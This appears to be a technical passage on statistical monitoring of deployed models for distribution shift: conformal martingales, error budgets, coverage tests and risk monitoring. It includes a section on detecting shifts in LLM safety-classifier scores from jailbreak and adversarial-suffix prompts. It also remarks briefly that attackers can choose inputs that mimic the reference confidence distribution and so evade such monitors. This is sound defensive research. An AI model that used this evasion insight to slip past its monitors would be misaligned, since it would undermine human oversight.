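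The strongest detectors in this table measure disagreement between models, and nobody appears to have compared CBD with them. Among them, Detectron needs the training data and new fine-tuning for every batch. D3M needs neither, but its results vary more from run to run. On a heart-disease dataset with batches of 20, it caught 25% of shifted batches on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

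High detection rates can also come with many false alarms. In one experiment in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Detectron raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 cases with samples of 100, and 1,493 with samples of 1,000. The paper counts all of them as false, but it studies shifts that harm accuracy, so some of the alarms may have been responses to real but harmless changes. Even so, the detector would have been almost useless to an operator who wanted alarms only for harmful shifts.

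*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper by other researchers, replicated three tests from the older benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues. These tests use raw pixels or projections of them instead of the classifier's outputs, and their detection rates were within three to five percentage points of the originals on average. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, neither KS test detected any of the adversarial shifts, and MMD detected 7%. Adversarial noise barely changes the distribution of individual pixels because it is designed to change the classifier's decision. In the CBD benchmark, by contrast, both CBD and the KS test on class probabilities had an AUROC of 100% on faint adversarial noise with batches of 1,000. For this type of shift, testing the classifier's outputs seems to matter more than which test the operator uses.

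In the most recent comparison, Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested detectors on others. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these other collections. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two curves instead of taking the largest gap, detected this shift consistently even with batches of 16. Most of the other tests improved as the batches grew to 64. The published detection rates cover only shifted batches, so a test that raised too many false alarms would also score well.

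## Testing batch after batch

A false-alarm rate of 1% applies to one batch. If an operator runs independent tests at that level on 100 unshifted batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. *When Your Model Stops Working* makes this its main objection to checking a model's calibration every day with an ordinary test.

### Overlapping windows and a shared reference

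Repeated tests are rarely independent. Many monitors test a sliding window, such as the latest 100 photographs, and move it forward one photograph at a time. Neighbouring windows then share 99 photographs, so false alarms tend to occur in runs. By a normal approximation, 100 successive windows tested at the 1% level have about a 7% chance of producing any false alarm, but they cover only 199 photographs. Over 10,000 photographs, the chance is 63% for 100 separate batches and above 99% for a sliding window, because the sliding window also tests every group of 100 consecutive photographs that overlaps two batches.

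A shared reference sample biases every test in the same direction. With 1,000 reference photographs and batches of 100, a test with an average false alarm rate of 1% has a rate above 2% for the tenth of operators with the unluckiest reference samples. Over 100 batches, their chance of at least one false alarm is about 88% or more, compared with at most 20% for the luckiest tenth.

### Spending an error budget

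The simplest remedy is to divide a fixed error budget among the tests. If the test on batch $t$ has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha_t$, the chance of any false alarm is at most $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \cdots$. This bound holds under any dependence between the tests, including dependence from overlapping windows or a shared reference.

Splitting a total false alarm probability of 5% equally across 100 batches leaves 0.05% for each test. In the running example, this lowers the critical count from 72 photographs to 65. If a shift reduces the true coverage from 80% to 71%, each batch raises an alarm with probability 63% under the old critical count and 11% under the new one, so the average wait for an alarm grows from less than two batches to about nine.

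An operator who has no end date for testing can test batch $t$ at level $\alpha_t = 0.05/(t(t+1))$, because these levels add up to 5% over an endless series. The level is 2.5% for the first batch, 0.045% for the tenth and 0.0005% for the hundredth, so a shift that starts late has to be large to be detected.

Testing each batch separately also wastes evidence. If 20 batches in a row each have 76 passes out of 100, none falls as low as the critical count of 72. Together they have 1,520 passes out of 2,000, which is about four standard deviations below the expected count.

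### Conformal test martingales

A *conformal test martingale* accumulates evidence across inputs through a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth and, before each photograph arrives, chooses a *betting function* $h$ that is non-negative and averages one over the interval from 0 to 1. Once the photograph's conformal p-value $p$ is known, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $h(p)$. If the distribution has not changed and each p-value is uniform regardless of the earlier ones, the multiplier averages one, so the bets are fair. The operator can feed in a batch one photograph at a time, in random order.

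*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting function $h(p) = 1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$. With $\varepsilon = -1$, this is $1.5 - p$, a bet on low p-values. The power function $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, from a family that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* implements, is a more aggressive bet. Here are both functions evaluated at the same four p-values.

| Step | p-value | $1.5 - p$ | Wealth | $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ | Wealth |
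|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.11 | 1.12 | 2.36 |

*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits how often such wealth can grow large by luck:

$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose that all bettors stop as soon as they have $c$. Fair bets keep their average wealth at no more than one, and everyone who has stopped holds at least $c$, so at most one bettor in $c$ can have stopped. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, however often the operator checks it. The first bettor's wealth of 2.11 is weak evidence of a shift because, under Ville's inequality, up to 47% of unshifted streams could reach it.

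Ville's inequality holds for every betting process, so its bound can be very conservative for a particular one. With the function $1.5 - p$, wealth after seven photographs is at most $1.5^7 \approx 17.1$. An operator who monitors only seven photographs therefore cannot get an alarm at a threshold of 20, whether or not the distribution has shifted.

In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the universal threshold with one computed from data. They apply the earlier comparison with held-out batches to whole streams, using each stream's highest wealth. With 99 unshifted streams, for example, a monitored stream raises an alarm at the 5% level when its wealth exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 maxima. The monitoring period must be fixed, because a longer stream has more chances to exceed the threshold.

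### A fixed reference or a growing one

Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be uniform given the earlier ones, and p-values computed from a fixed reference sample aren't. In the earlier example with five reference scores, if one photograph has a p-value of 3/6, the chance that the next one also gets 3/6 rises from 1/6 to 2/7. At fair odds for six equally likely values, a bet on a repeat pays six units for each unit staked. Its average return is $6 \times 2/7 = 1.71$ units, even though the distribution hasn't shifted.

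The error also builds up over time. Suppose the threshold with 80% coverage on the 10,000 reference photographs has a true coverage of 79.6%, one standard error lower. A bettor who guessed this figure would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 60,000 unshifted photographs, or 600 batches. For this reason, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* warns that Ville's bound doesn't automatically hold for p-values from a fixed split. Simulating entire streams, each with its own mock reference sample, gives a cut-off that accounts for the shared reference sample over a set period.

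The operator can solve the problem exactly with a growing reference, ranking each new score among all the scores so far and then adding it to the reference. If the distribution has not shifted, the rank of the newest score is independent of the order of the earlier ones, so with random tie-breaking the p-values are independent and uniform.

After a shift, however, the growing reference fills up with shifted photographs, and the evidence fades. Let $c$ be the share of the reference from before the shift, and let $F_P$ and $F_Q$ be the curves of the old and new scores. A new photograph comes from $Q$, but its rank is relative to a mixture with the curve $cF_P + (1-c)F_Q$. The difference is

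$$F_Q - \big(cF_P + (1-c)F_Q\big) = c\,(F_Q - F_P),$$

so the p-values depart from uniformity by $c$ times the largest gap between the old and new curves. The following figures assume 10,000 old photographs and a gap of 0.10.

| Shifted photographs in the reference | Share of old photographs | Departure from uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 90,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

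For small shifts, each photograph provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of the departure. The total over an endless stream is about what the first 10,000 shifted photographs would provide with the shift at full strength. If that isn't enough to raise an alarm, further monitoring is unlikely to help.

*Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025) proves that the departure persists if the share of old data stays fixed as the stream grows, which agrees with the calculation above. However, its exact finite-sample formula seems too general. The formula makes the chance that the newest score occupies a given place in the sorted list proportional to how much more common that score has become. This is correct for the first photograph after the change, but the theorem also states it for all later ones. When only one photograph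 in thousands predates the change, the newest rank has to be nearly uniform, yet the formula still gives a clear departure from uniformity.

No choice of bets can avoid the fading altogether. A second paper by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, considers a stream that changes after its first $T$ inputs. This stream differs from one drawn entirely from the new distribution only in those $T$ inputs, however long the monitoring continues. The paper proves that if a detector's lifetime false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution, it detects some changes with a probability barely above 5%. A large initial reference sample makes $T$ large and weakens this limit.

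### Shifts that begin late

A single betting process is also slow to detect a late shift, because bets that are fair on average still lose money on most streams. With the function $1.5 - p$, the logarithm of wealth falls by an average of 0.045 per unshifted photograph, so typical wealth after 1,000 of them is about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. Even if every later p-value were close to zero, the process would need about 119 more photographs to reach a wealth of 20, while a new process would need eight.

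The remedy is to start a new process at every photograph and share the initial unit of wealth among them. *When Your Model Stops Working* gives the process that starts at photograph $k$ a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. These are the same weights as in the error budget, and they add up to one. Let $M_t$ be the total wealth of the processes that have started by photograph $t$, and let $e_t$ be the multiplier at that photograph. Then

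$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right),$$

so the operator has to store only one number. A process that starts right after 1,000 quiet photographs has a share of about one-millionth, so it must grow about 20-million-fold to trigger an alarm by itself. With p-values near zero, that takes 42 photographs instead of 119.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show that the detection delay of an ordinary conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. With restarts and well-chosen bets, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time, and no valid method can do better in the long run. In one simulation, the mean of normal data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the lifetime false-alarm rate was at most 5%. When the change came at the latest times tested, the ordinary martingale's median delay was about 350 times that of the restarted version.

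An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms may prefer to control the *average run length*, the mean time to the first false alarm. Giving every restarted process a full unit of wealth keeps this mean at or above the alarm threshold. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that early false alarms can still be frequent when the average is long. Their version also limits the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ inputs to at most $m$ divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 20,000, for example, the probability of a false alarm within the first 1,000 inputs is at most 5%.

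### Scanning for the block with the worst coverage

Restarts have a counterpart for coverage counts. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) monitor label coverage when the true label arrives after each prediction. For a block of inputs from time $s$ to time $t$, they compute the *block coverage error*, the number of covered labels minus the number expected at the target coverage.

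Suppose the target coverage is 90%, but actual coverage drifts up and then down, so the prediction sets contain 950 of the first 1,000 labels and 850 of the next 1,000. Over all 2,000 labels, the error is $50 - 50 = 0$, so a monitor that only counts from the beginning detects nothing. Over the second block alone, the error is −50, which is more than five standard deviations below zero.

Their detector, DriftDetect, therefore tries every starting time $j$ in the current window. At the latest time $t$ it computes

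$$Z_j = \frac{|\text{block coverage error from } j \text{ to } t|}{\sqrt{t-j+1}}$$

and reports drift if any $Z_j$ exceeds a threshold $\sigma$. The square root puts short and long blocks on the same scale, because chance errors grow with the square root of the block's length. After an alarm, the method discards its old data and begins to learn a new prediction threshold. While there is no alarm, it updates the prediction threshold after rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on inputs, and each round starts a new window.

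Liang and colleagues measure success by the total gap between actual and target coverage over $T$ inputs. With $N$ abrupt changes, this total grows no faster than $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The proof uses $\sigma = 24\sqrt{\log(4\tau)}$, where $\tau$ is the time when the current round began.

That threshold is far too high for a practical alarm. In the round that begins at input 3,280 and lasts 6,561 inputs, $\sigma$ is 73.9. With a target of 90%, the largest possible $Z_j$ in that round is $0.9\sqrt{6{,}561} = 72.9$, reached only if every prediction set misses. In earlier rounds, the largest possible $Z_j$ is even further below $\sigma$. With the published threshold, the alarm can't go off in the first 9,840 inputs, even if coverage drops to zero. An operator should set $\sigma$ by simulating unshifted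 streams.

The same scan would work without labels if it counted photographs that pass a confidence threshold. Each simulated stream would then also need its own mock reference sample.

### Monitoring safety classifiers

Safety classifiers score the prompts sent to a language model for harmfulness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured how quickly a sliding-window KS test detects a change in these scores. The study used two small fine-tuned classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two built on much larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. Repeating the test with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 100 and 200 prompts, gave 800 runs in total.

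The first full window of scores served as the reference. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 unshifted streams, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima. This threshold accounts for the overlap between windows, but it is valid only for streams of similar length.

Every shifted stream raised an alarm. In 694 runs, or 86.8%, the alarm came after the shift and the matching unshifted stream raised none. The other 106 runs had false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with windows of 100 and 45.6 with windows of 200. The delay varied a lot by classifier and type of shift, as these averages over both window sizes show.

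| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Public jailbreak prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

The delays were short partly because the task was easy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless. A subtler change would take longer to detect.

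False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The threshold, the 97th percentile of 50 maxima, lies between the second and third largest, so chance variation in the calibration streams alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Several hundred streams would give a more stable threshold.

Leong also tried a conformal betting method with 50 processes, each starting one prompt after the last. The method raises an alarm when the wealth of any process reaches 1,000, which is $50/0.05$. For each classifier, at most 1% of 200 unshifted streams raised an alarm. The method has no proven lifetime guarantee, because its reference is fixed and dividing 5% by 50 covers only 50 starting times, while a long stream has many more. Leong names an error budget over all starting times as one remedy. The unshifted streams were also drawn from the same 500 scores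 as the reference, so the low false-alarm rates don't reflect the effect of an unlucky reference sample.

### Detection delay in windows and sequential tests

In the safety-classifier study, the size of the reference sample mattered more than the choice between a window and a sequential test. Leong compared the KS test with another betting test, which bets on the average score and uses the whole history. At first, the betting test drew on 500 reference scores and the KS test on only 100. When 30% of the later prompts were shifted, the betting test detected the shift in all 10 streams and the KS test in 4. With the same 500 scores, the KS test also detected all 10, with an average delay of 72 prompts compared with 123 for the betting test. Across 120 streams with abrupt shifts, the average delay was 27.5 prompts for the KS test and 35.7 for the betting test.

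A fixed window is weak at detecting a permanent change in a small share of the inputs. Leong simulated streams in which 12% of the scores were shifted. The KS test with a window of 100 detected the shift in 55% of the streams, after an average of 1,421 prompts. CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of deviations and resets it to zero when it turns negative, detected the shift in all of the streams, after an average of 88 prompts. It could also detect a shift in only 4% of the scores, after about 930 prompts. The actual false-alarm rates were similar, at 8% for the KS test and 6% for CUSUM.

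Both tests need calibration data that resemble real traffic. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code and creative writing, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixture was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

*When Your Model Stops Working* compares detectors on a larger scale, using 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 unshifted and 2,500 shifted inputs. Its own detector, PITMonitor, uses a growing reference and restarted bets, and needs the true outcomes. ADWIN adapts the length of its window, and KSWIN repeats a KS test within a sliding window. Both ran with a software library's default settings.

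| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Average delay, abrupt shift | Average delay, shift that spreads in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 115 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 | 656 |

KSWIN's short delay on abrupt shifts was measured only on the 3% of streams in which it hadn't already raised a false alarm. ADWIN beats PITMonitor on every measure here. But ADWIN's false-alarm rate was measured over 2,500 inputs and could rise on a longer stream, while PITMonitor's lifetime rate stays below 5% if its assumptions hold.

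WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, aims to avoid alarms caused by harmless changes in the mix of inputs. It uses one martingale to monitor the inputs alone and another to monitor prediction errors, which requires labels. When the first signals a change, the second switches to p-values weighted by density ratios estimated from the incoming data. In 200 runs on medical-spending data, a shift after 500 inputs left label coverage at or above its 90% target. On average, an ordinary conformal martingale's wealth still crossed the alarm threshold, but the weighted martingale's did not. The guarantee requires accurate density ratios. A correction to the paper added another condition, that the distribution of each new input may depend on which values came before but not on their order.

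Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly their method and an earlier sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas detect harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The earlier test tracks how often prediction sets miss the true label. With a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1%, average delays on three datasets were between 115 and 192 observations for the weighted and ordinary martingales, and between 475 and 813 for the earlier test.

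The gap was much smaller when the methods controlled the average run length instead, set to 20,000. On the medical-spending data, the average delay was 102 observations for the martingale method and 111 for the other method. On the bicycle-rental data, the delays were nearly equal, at 156 and 154. Waiting for full batches made a larger difference. When the other method processed the medical data in groups of 50 instead of one observation at a time, its average delay rose from 111 observations to 197.

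## Shifts that coverage tests miss and alarms that do not matter

The number of inputs in a batch limits how small a shift a coverage test can detect. Take one threshold with acceptance coverage $c_0$ before a shift and $c_1$ after it, and suppose that the reference sample is large enough for the operator to know $c_0$ almost exactly. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm when a batch of $m$ inputs has coverage below

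$$c_0 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c_0(1-c_0)}{m}}.$$

After the shift, the batch's coverage averages $c_1$, and in 90% of batches it is below

$$c_1 + 1.282\sqrt{\frac{c_1(1-c_1)}{m}}.$$

The power is 90% when these two limits are equal. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{c_0(1-c_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{c_1(1-c_1)}}{c_0-c_1}\right)^2.$$

The operator needs about 50 inputs to detect a fall in coverage from 0.5 to 0.3, and about 850 to detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.45. The formula uses a normal approximation, so it slightly underestimates the number needed when batches are small. With 50 inputs, the exact binomial test has a power of 86%. In the running example, detecting a fall from 80% to 71% requires about 190 photographs, so a batch of 100 detects it only 63% of the time.

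Often only a share $s$ of the batch has shifted, and coverage then falls by $s(c_0-c_1)$ instead of $c_0-c_1$. The formula for the required batch size has the square of this drop in its denominator, so the required size grows roughly as $1/s^2$. In the following table, coverage is 0.5 for ordinary inputs and 0.3 for shifted ones.

| Share of inputs shifted | Coverage of the batch | Batch size for 90% power | Shifted inputs in that batch |
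|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 → 0.30 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.50 → 0.40 | 210 | 105 |
| 25% | 0.50 → 0.45 | 850 | 210 |
| 10% | 0.50 → 0.48 | 5,350 | 535 |
| 5% | 0.50 → 0.49 | 21,400 | 1,070 |

Even the number of shifted inputs has to grow as their share shrinks, because the ordinary inputs add noise.

A small reference sample raises the required batch size further. For a small shift, noise in the $n$ reference scores raises it from $m$ to roughly $m/(1-m/n)$. The batch of 850 becomes about 930 with 10,000 reference scores and about 5,800 with 1,000. With fewer than 850 reference scores, no batch is large enough to reach 90% power.

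### Shifts that leave the confidences unchanged

A larger batch doesn't help detect a shift that doesn't change the distribution of the score. The next table gives invented results for batches of 100 photographs. Each count is the average for batches of that kind.

| What has changed | Confidence at least 0.9 | Confidence at least 0.7 | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 80 | 85 |
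| 20 vans in new colours, which the classifier takes for ambulances with its usual range of confidence | 40 | 80 | 68 |
| More glare by day, better lighting by night | 40 | 80 | 85 |
| 20 unfamiliar objects, which the classifier labels with confidence above 0.9 | 52 | 84 | 68 |

The classifier gets 17 fewer answers right because of the vans, but coverage doesn't change at either threshold. The classifier now predicts "ambulance" about 20 times more often per batch, so black-box shift detection, which compares the frequencies of predictions, would easily detect the shift. An operator can run both tests, each at the 2.5% level.

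In the third row, two changes cancel. Suppose half the photographs were taken by day and half at night. Before the change, 45 of the 50 daytime photographs and 35 of the 50 night ones passed the threshold of 0.7. Now 35 daytime and 45 night photographs pass, so the total is still 80. If the two groups have swapped their entire distributions of confidence, no test of the pooled confidences can detect the change. Comparing daytime photographs only with daytime references would reveal it. With 50 photographs, a binomial test at the 5% level detects a fall from 90% to 70% about 96% of the time.

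The unfamiliar objects raise coverage, so a detector with only lower bounds rates this batch as better than normal. The two-sided version of CBD also has an upper bound, which can catch the shift. If nothing had changed, 52 or more photographs would reach a confidence of 0.9 only about 1% of the time. But if the classifier gave the unfamiliar objects its usual range of confidence, as it did the vans, the upper bound would not detect them. An attacker who chooses inputs whose confidences follow the reference distribution will also escape any test that uses only confidence.

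### Concept shift and label coverage

Tests without labels cannot detect pure concept shift, in which only the relation between inputs and labels changes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm in 5% of batches after the change, however large the batches are.

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that unlabelled tests can still detect shifts other than covariate shift, particularly when the operator can make assumptions about the shift. Black-box shift detection, for example, assumes label shift.

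Unlabelled inputs can also give a rough estimate of how far label coverage has fallen. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated prediction sets to 90% label coverage on ImageNet and applied them to sketches of the same objects. One method's coverage fell to 64%, and that of two methods with smaller sets fell to 38%. To correct the sets without labels, they find the confidence below which 10% of the new images fall, then check what share of the old images fall below it. If the new images have lower confidence, that share may be only 3%, so they recalibrate the sets to miss 3% of the old labels instead of 10%. They use the smaller of this estimate and a second one. This correction nearly closed the coverage gap on several natural shifts, but they note that no method can guarantee this in general.

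Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive a guaranteed bound on the loss of coverage. The true label's score is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the possible labels. At a single threshold, label coverage is therefore at least the share of prediction sets that contain every label and at most the share that contain at least one. With a thousand possible labels, almost no set contains all of them and nearly every set contains at least one, so coverage could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that their bounds can be loose when nothing is known about the shift.

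Real changes in the relation between inputs and labels often alter the inputs too. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests models on two such changes. In C-MAPSS, a simulation of aircraft engines, models that predict remaining life were trained on engines with compressor faults and tested on engines that could also have fan faults. In the Air Quality data, models that convert a cheap sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels were trained on data from before December 2004 and tested on the winter that followed. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. Across the two datasets and 11 methods, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time on average.

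Lawal and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of shift requires labels. That is true when only the relation between inputs and labels changes, but their results suggest that the winter inputs had changed considerably. They trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used it to weight the calibration data. The weighted calibration sample was equivalent to about 579 equally weighted points for ordinary test data, but only 33 for the winter data. They didn't run any batch detectors. A test on the inputs might well have raised an alarm, but it could not have measured the damage to the intervals.

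Once labels arrive, a fall of this size is easy to detect. If label coverage is 95%, an operator can check 40 labelled inputs and raise an alarm when the intervals miss at least five. With independent inputs and a large calibration sample, this test has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and detects a fall to 81% with probability 90%. With a smaller calibration sample, the operator should use the Beta-Binomial distribution instead of the binomial. The labelled inputs must also be chosen at random. If people label only the cases that look doubtful, coverage will seem too low even when nothing has changed.

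### When average coverage hides a class

Average label coverage can be on target while coverage for one class is poor. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for each class after several shifts, with a target of 90%. They compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, fitting both on labels from before the shift.

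| Shift | Classes | Average and worst class, one threshold | Average and worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88% and 70% | 88% and 77% |
| Clean to corrupted photographs | 100 | 84% and 39% | 82% and 67% |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% and 19% | 97% and 86% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% and 46% | 95% and 62% |

In the third row, the prediction sets missed the true label for four in five images of one class, but an operator who checked only the average would think the sets were too cautious. Separate thresholds helped the worst class in all four cases but made the sets larger. On the last shift, the average set grew from about 5 labels to 14.

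Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can't always fix this, however much there is. Suppose photographs of vans can be clear or blurred, and blurred vans get worse scores. A new batch contains both kinds of photograph, but without labels the operator can't tell whether the blurred ones include vans. If they do, the threshold for vans must be more lenient. A method without labels produces the same sets in either case, so to be safe it must include "van" in sets that may not need it.

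Their remedy is to label some new examples of every class. With 60 classes, a coverage target of 90% and an overall failure probability of 5%, they need at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. They need this many because all the labeled examples of a class could happen to be among its easier 90%. With 74 examples, the probability of this is $0.9^{74}$, or about 0.04%, which is just small enough once the method allows for 60 classes. If a class has fewer labels, the method has to include it in every prediction set.

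Even 74 labels give very cautious thresholds. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the new data, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.3 times as large. Bringing every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value takes a total number of labels proportional to $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$ for $K$ classes, so halving the error takes about four times as many. If the operator labels inputs at random, rare classes increase the number needed. In a simulation with 345 classes and a 10:1 imbalance, labeling about 31,000 random inputs still left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

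### Dependent inputs and unsuitable references

An alarm can also occur when nothing important has changed. Suppose today's 100 photographs are really 20 bursts of five. Let $r$ be the correlation between two photographs in the same burst, where each counts as 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 if it fails. With bursts of $g$ photographs, the variance of batch coverage is $1+(g-1)r$ times the binomial variance. The batch therefore contains as much information about coverage as

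$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(g-1)r}$$

independent photographs. With $g = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, the 100 photographs are worth only 33.

The standard deviation of coverage then rises from 4 percentage points to 6.9. At the usual critical count of 72, the false-alarm rate rises from about 3.5% to 14%. To bring it down to 5%, the operator has to lower the critical count to 68, and today's batch, with 71 passes, no longer raises an alarm. In video, the correlation fades gradually instead of stopping at the end of a burst. If it is 0.9 between neighbouring frames and shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, 100 frames estimate coverage about as precisely as six independent ones.

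The operator can estimate the effective sample size without knowing $r$ by dividing older photographs into batches collected the same way as new ones and measuring how much coverage varies between them. If the standard deviation is 6.9 points when the binomial formula predicts 4, the effective sample size is $100 \times (4/6.9)^2 \approx 34$.

Mixing day and night photographs in the reference sample can also cause false alarms and missed shifts. Suppose 90% of daytime photographs and 70% of night ones pass the threshold, and the reference sample has equal numbers of each, so overall coverage is 80%. Each new batch comes entirely from one period. About 70% of normal night batches raise an alarm, while normal daytime batches almost never do. If daytime coverage falls from 90% to 80%, the test raises an alarm only about 3.5% of the time. Using separate reference samples for day and night solves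 both problems.

The reference sample may also differ from normal traffic for reasons unrelated to time. Lawal and colleagues found an example in the engine data, which has many measurements per engine. When they calibrated on random measurements, many came from engines used to train the model, so the calibration errors were too small. On new engines with the same kind of fault, one conformal method had a coverage of 90% instead of 96%, and 78% instead of 90% in the worst range of remaining life. Setting aside whole engines for calibration avoided this loss. An operator monitoring the version calibrated on random measurements would conclude that the engines had changed, when the problem was in the reference sample.

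Small mismatches cause more false alarms when batches are large. Suppose normal traffic has a coverage of 79% and the reference distribution 80%, perhaps because someone removed a few blurred photographs. With 10,000 reference photographs, the false-alarm rate rises only to about 6% for batches of 100, but to about 55% for batches of 10,000. The difference the test detects is real, but the operator probably doesn't care about it.

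### Shifts that do little harm

A large shift may leave the model's accuracy unchanged. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, counting an alteration as harmful if it raised the error rate by 10 percentage points. Of three alterations, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this looks milder than blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag over it. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to colour photographs and checked whether label coverage fell by more than 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered coverage that much.

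Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment to study eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same change over time. The loss of label coverage ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Standard shift detectors raised alarms on all eight tasks and could not distinguish the negligible losses from the catastrophic ones. A model's reliance on its single most important input predicted the loss better, and an operator can measure it before deployment. This worked for models built from decision trees but did not detect the failures that Lee observed in neural networks.

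A fall in confidence is more relevant to accuracy than a change in something like the average brightness of the photographs, because models usually make more mistakes when they are less confident. If a classifier's confidences still match its accuracy after the shift, a drop in average confidence from 85% to 80% means it now makes five more errors per 100 inputs. However, the operator needs labels to check whether they still match.

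### Monitoring the error rate directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid alarms about harmless shifts by testing the error rate itself. They first compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's error rate before deployment, using labelled data. As new labels arrive, they compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment. They raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is a sequential one, which holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. The method also works for other measures of loss, provided that they have a maximum and a minimum. It requires independent inputs but allows their distribution to keep changing, and the labels may arrive late or in batches.

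Averaging over the whole deployment makes the method slow to raise an alarm after a long period of low error. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%, and the operator tolerates an average of 15%. The true average takes another 333 inputs to reach 15%, so even an operator who knew the error rate exactly would have to wait that long.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead. Their method is a betting process like those in sequential shift detection, but it bets on errors instead of p-values. If the highest acceptable error rate is $\varepsilon$, and $z_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the bettor's wealth is multiplied at each step by

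$$1 + \lambda_t(z_t - \varepsilon),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and $\lambda_t = 2$, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the bet is fair. At 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 16% per input and reaches 10 after about 15 inputs. An alarm at that level has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 10%.

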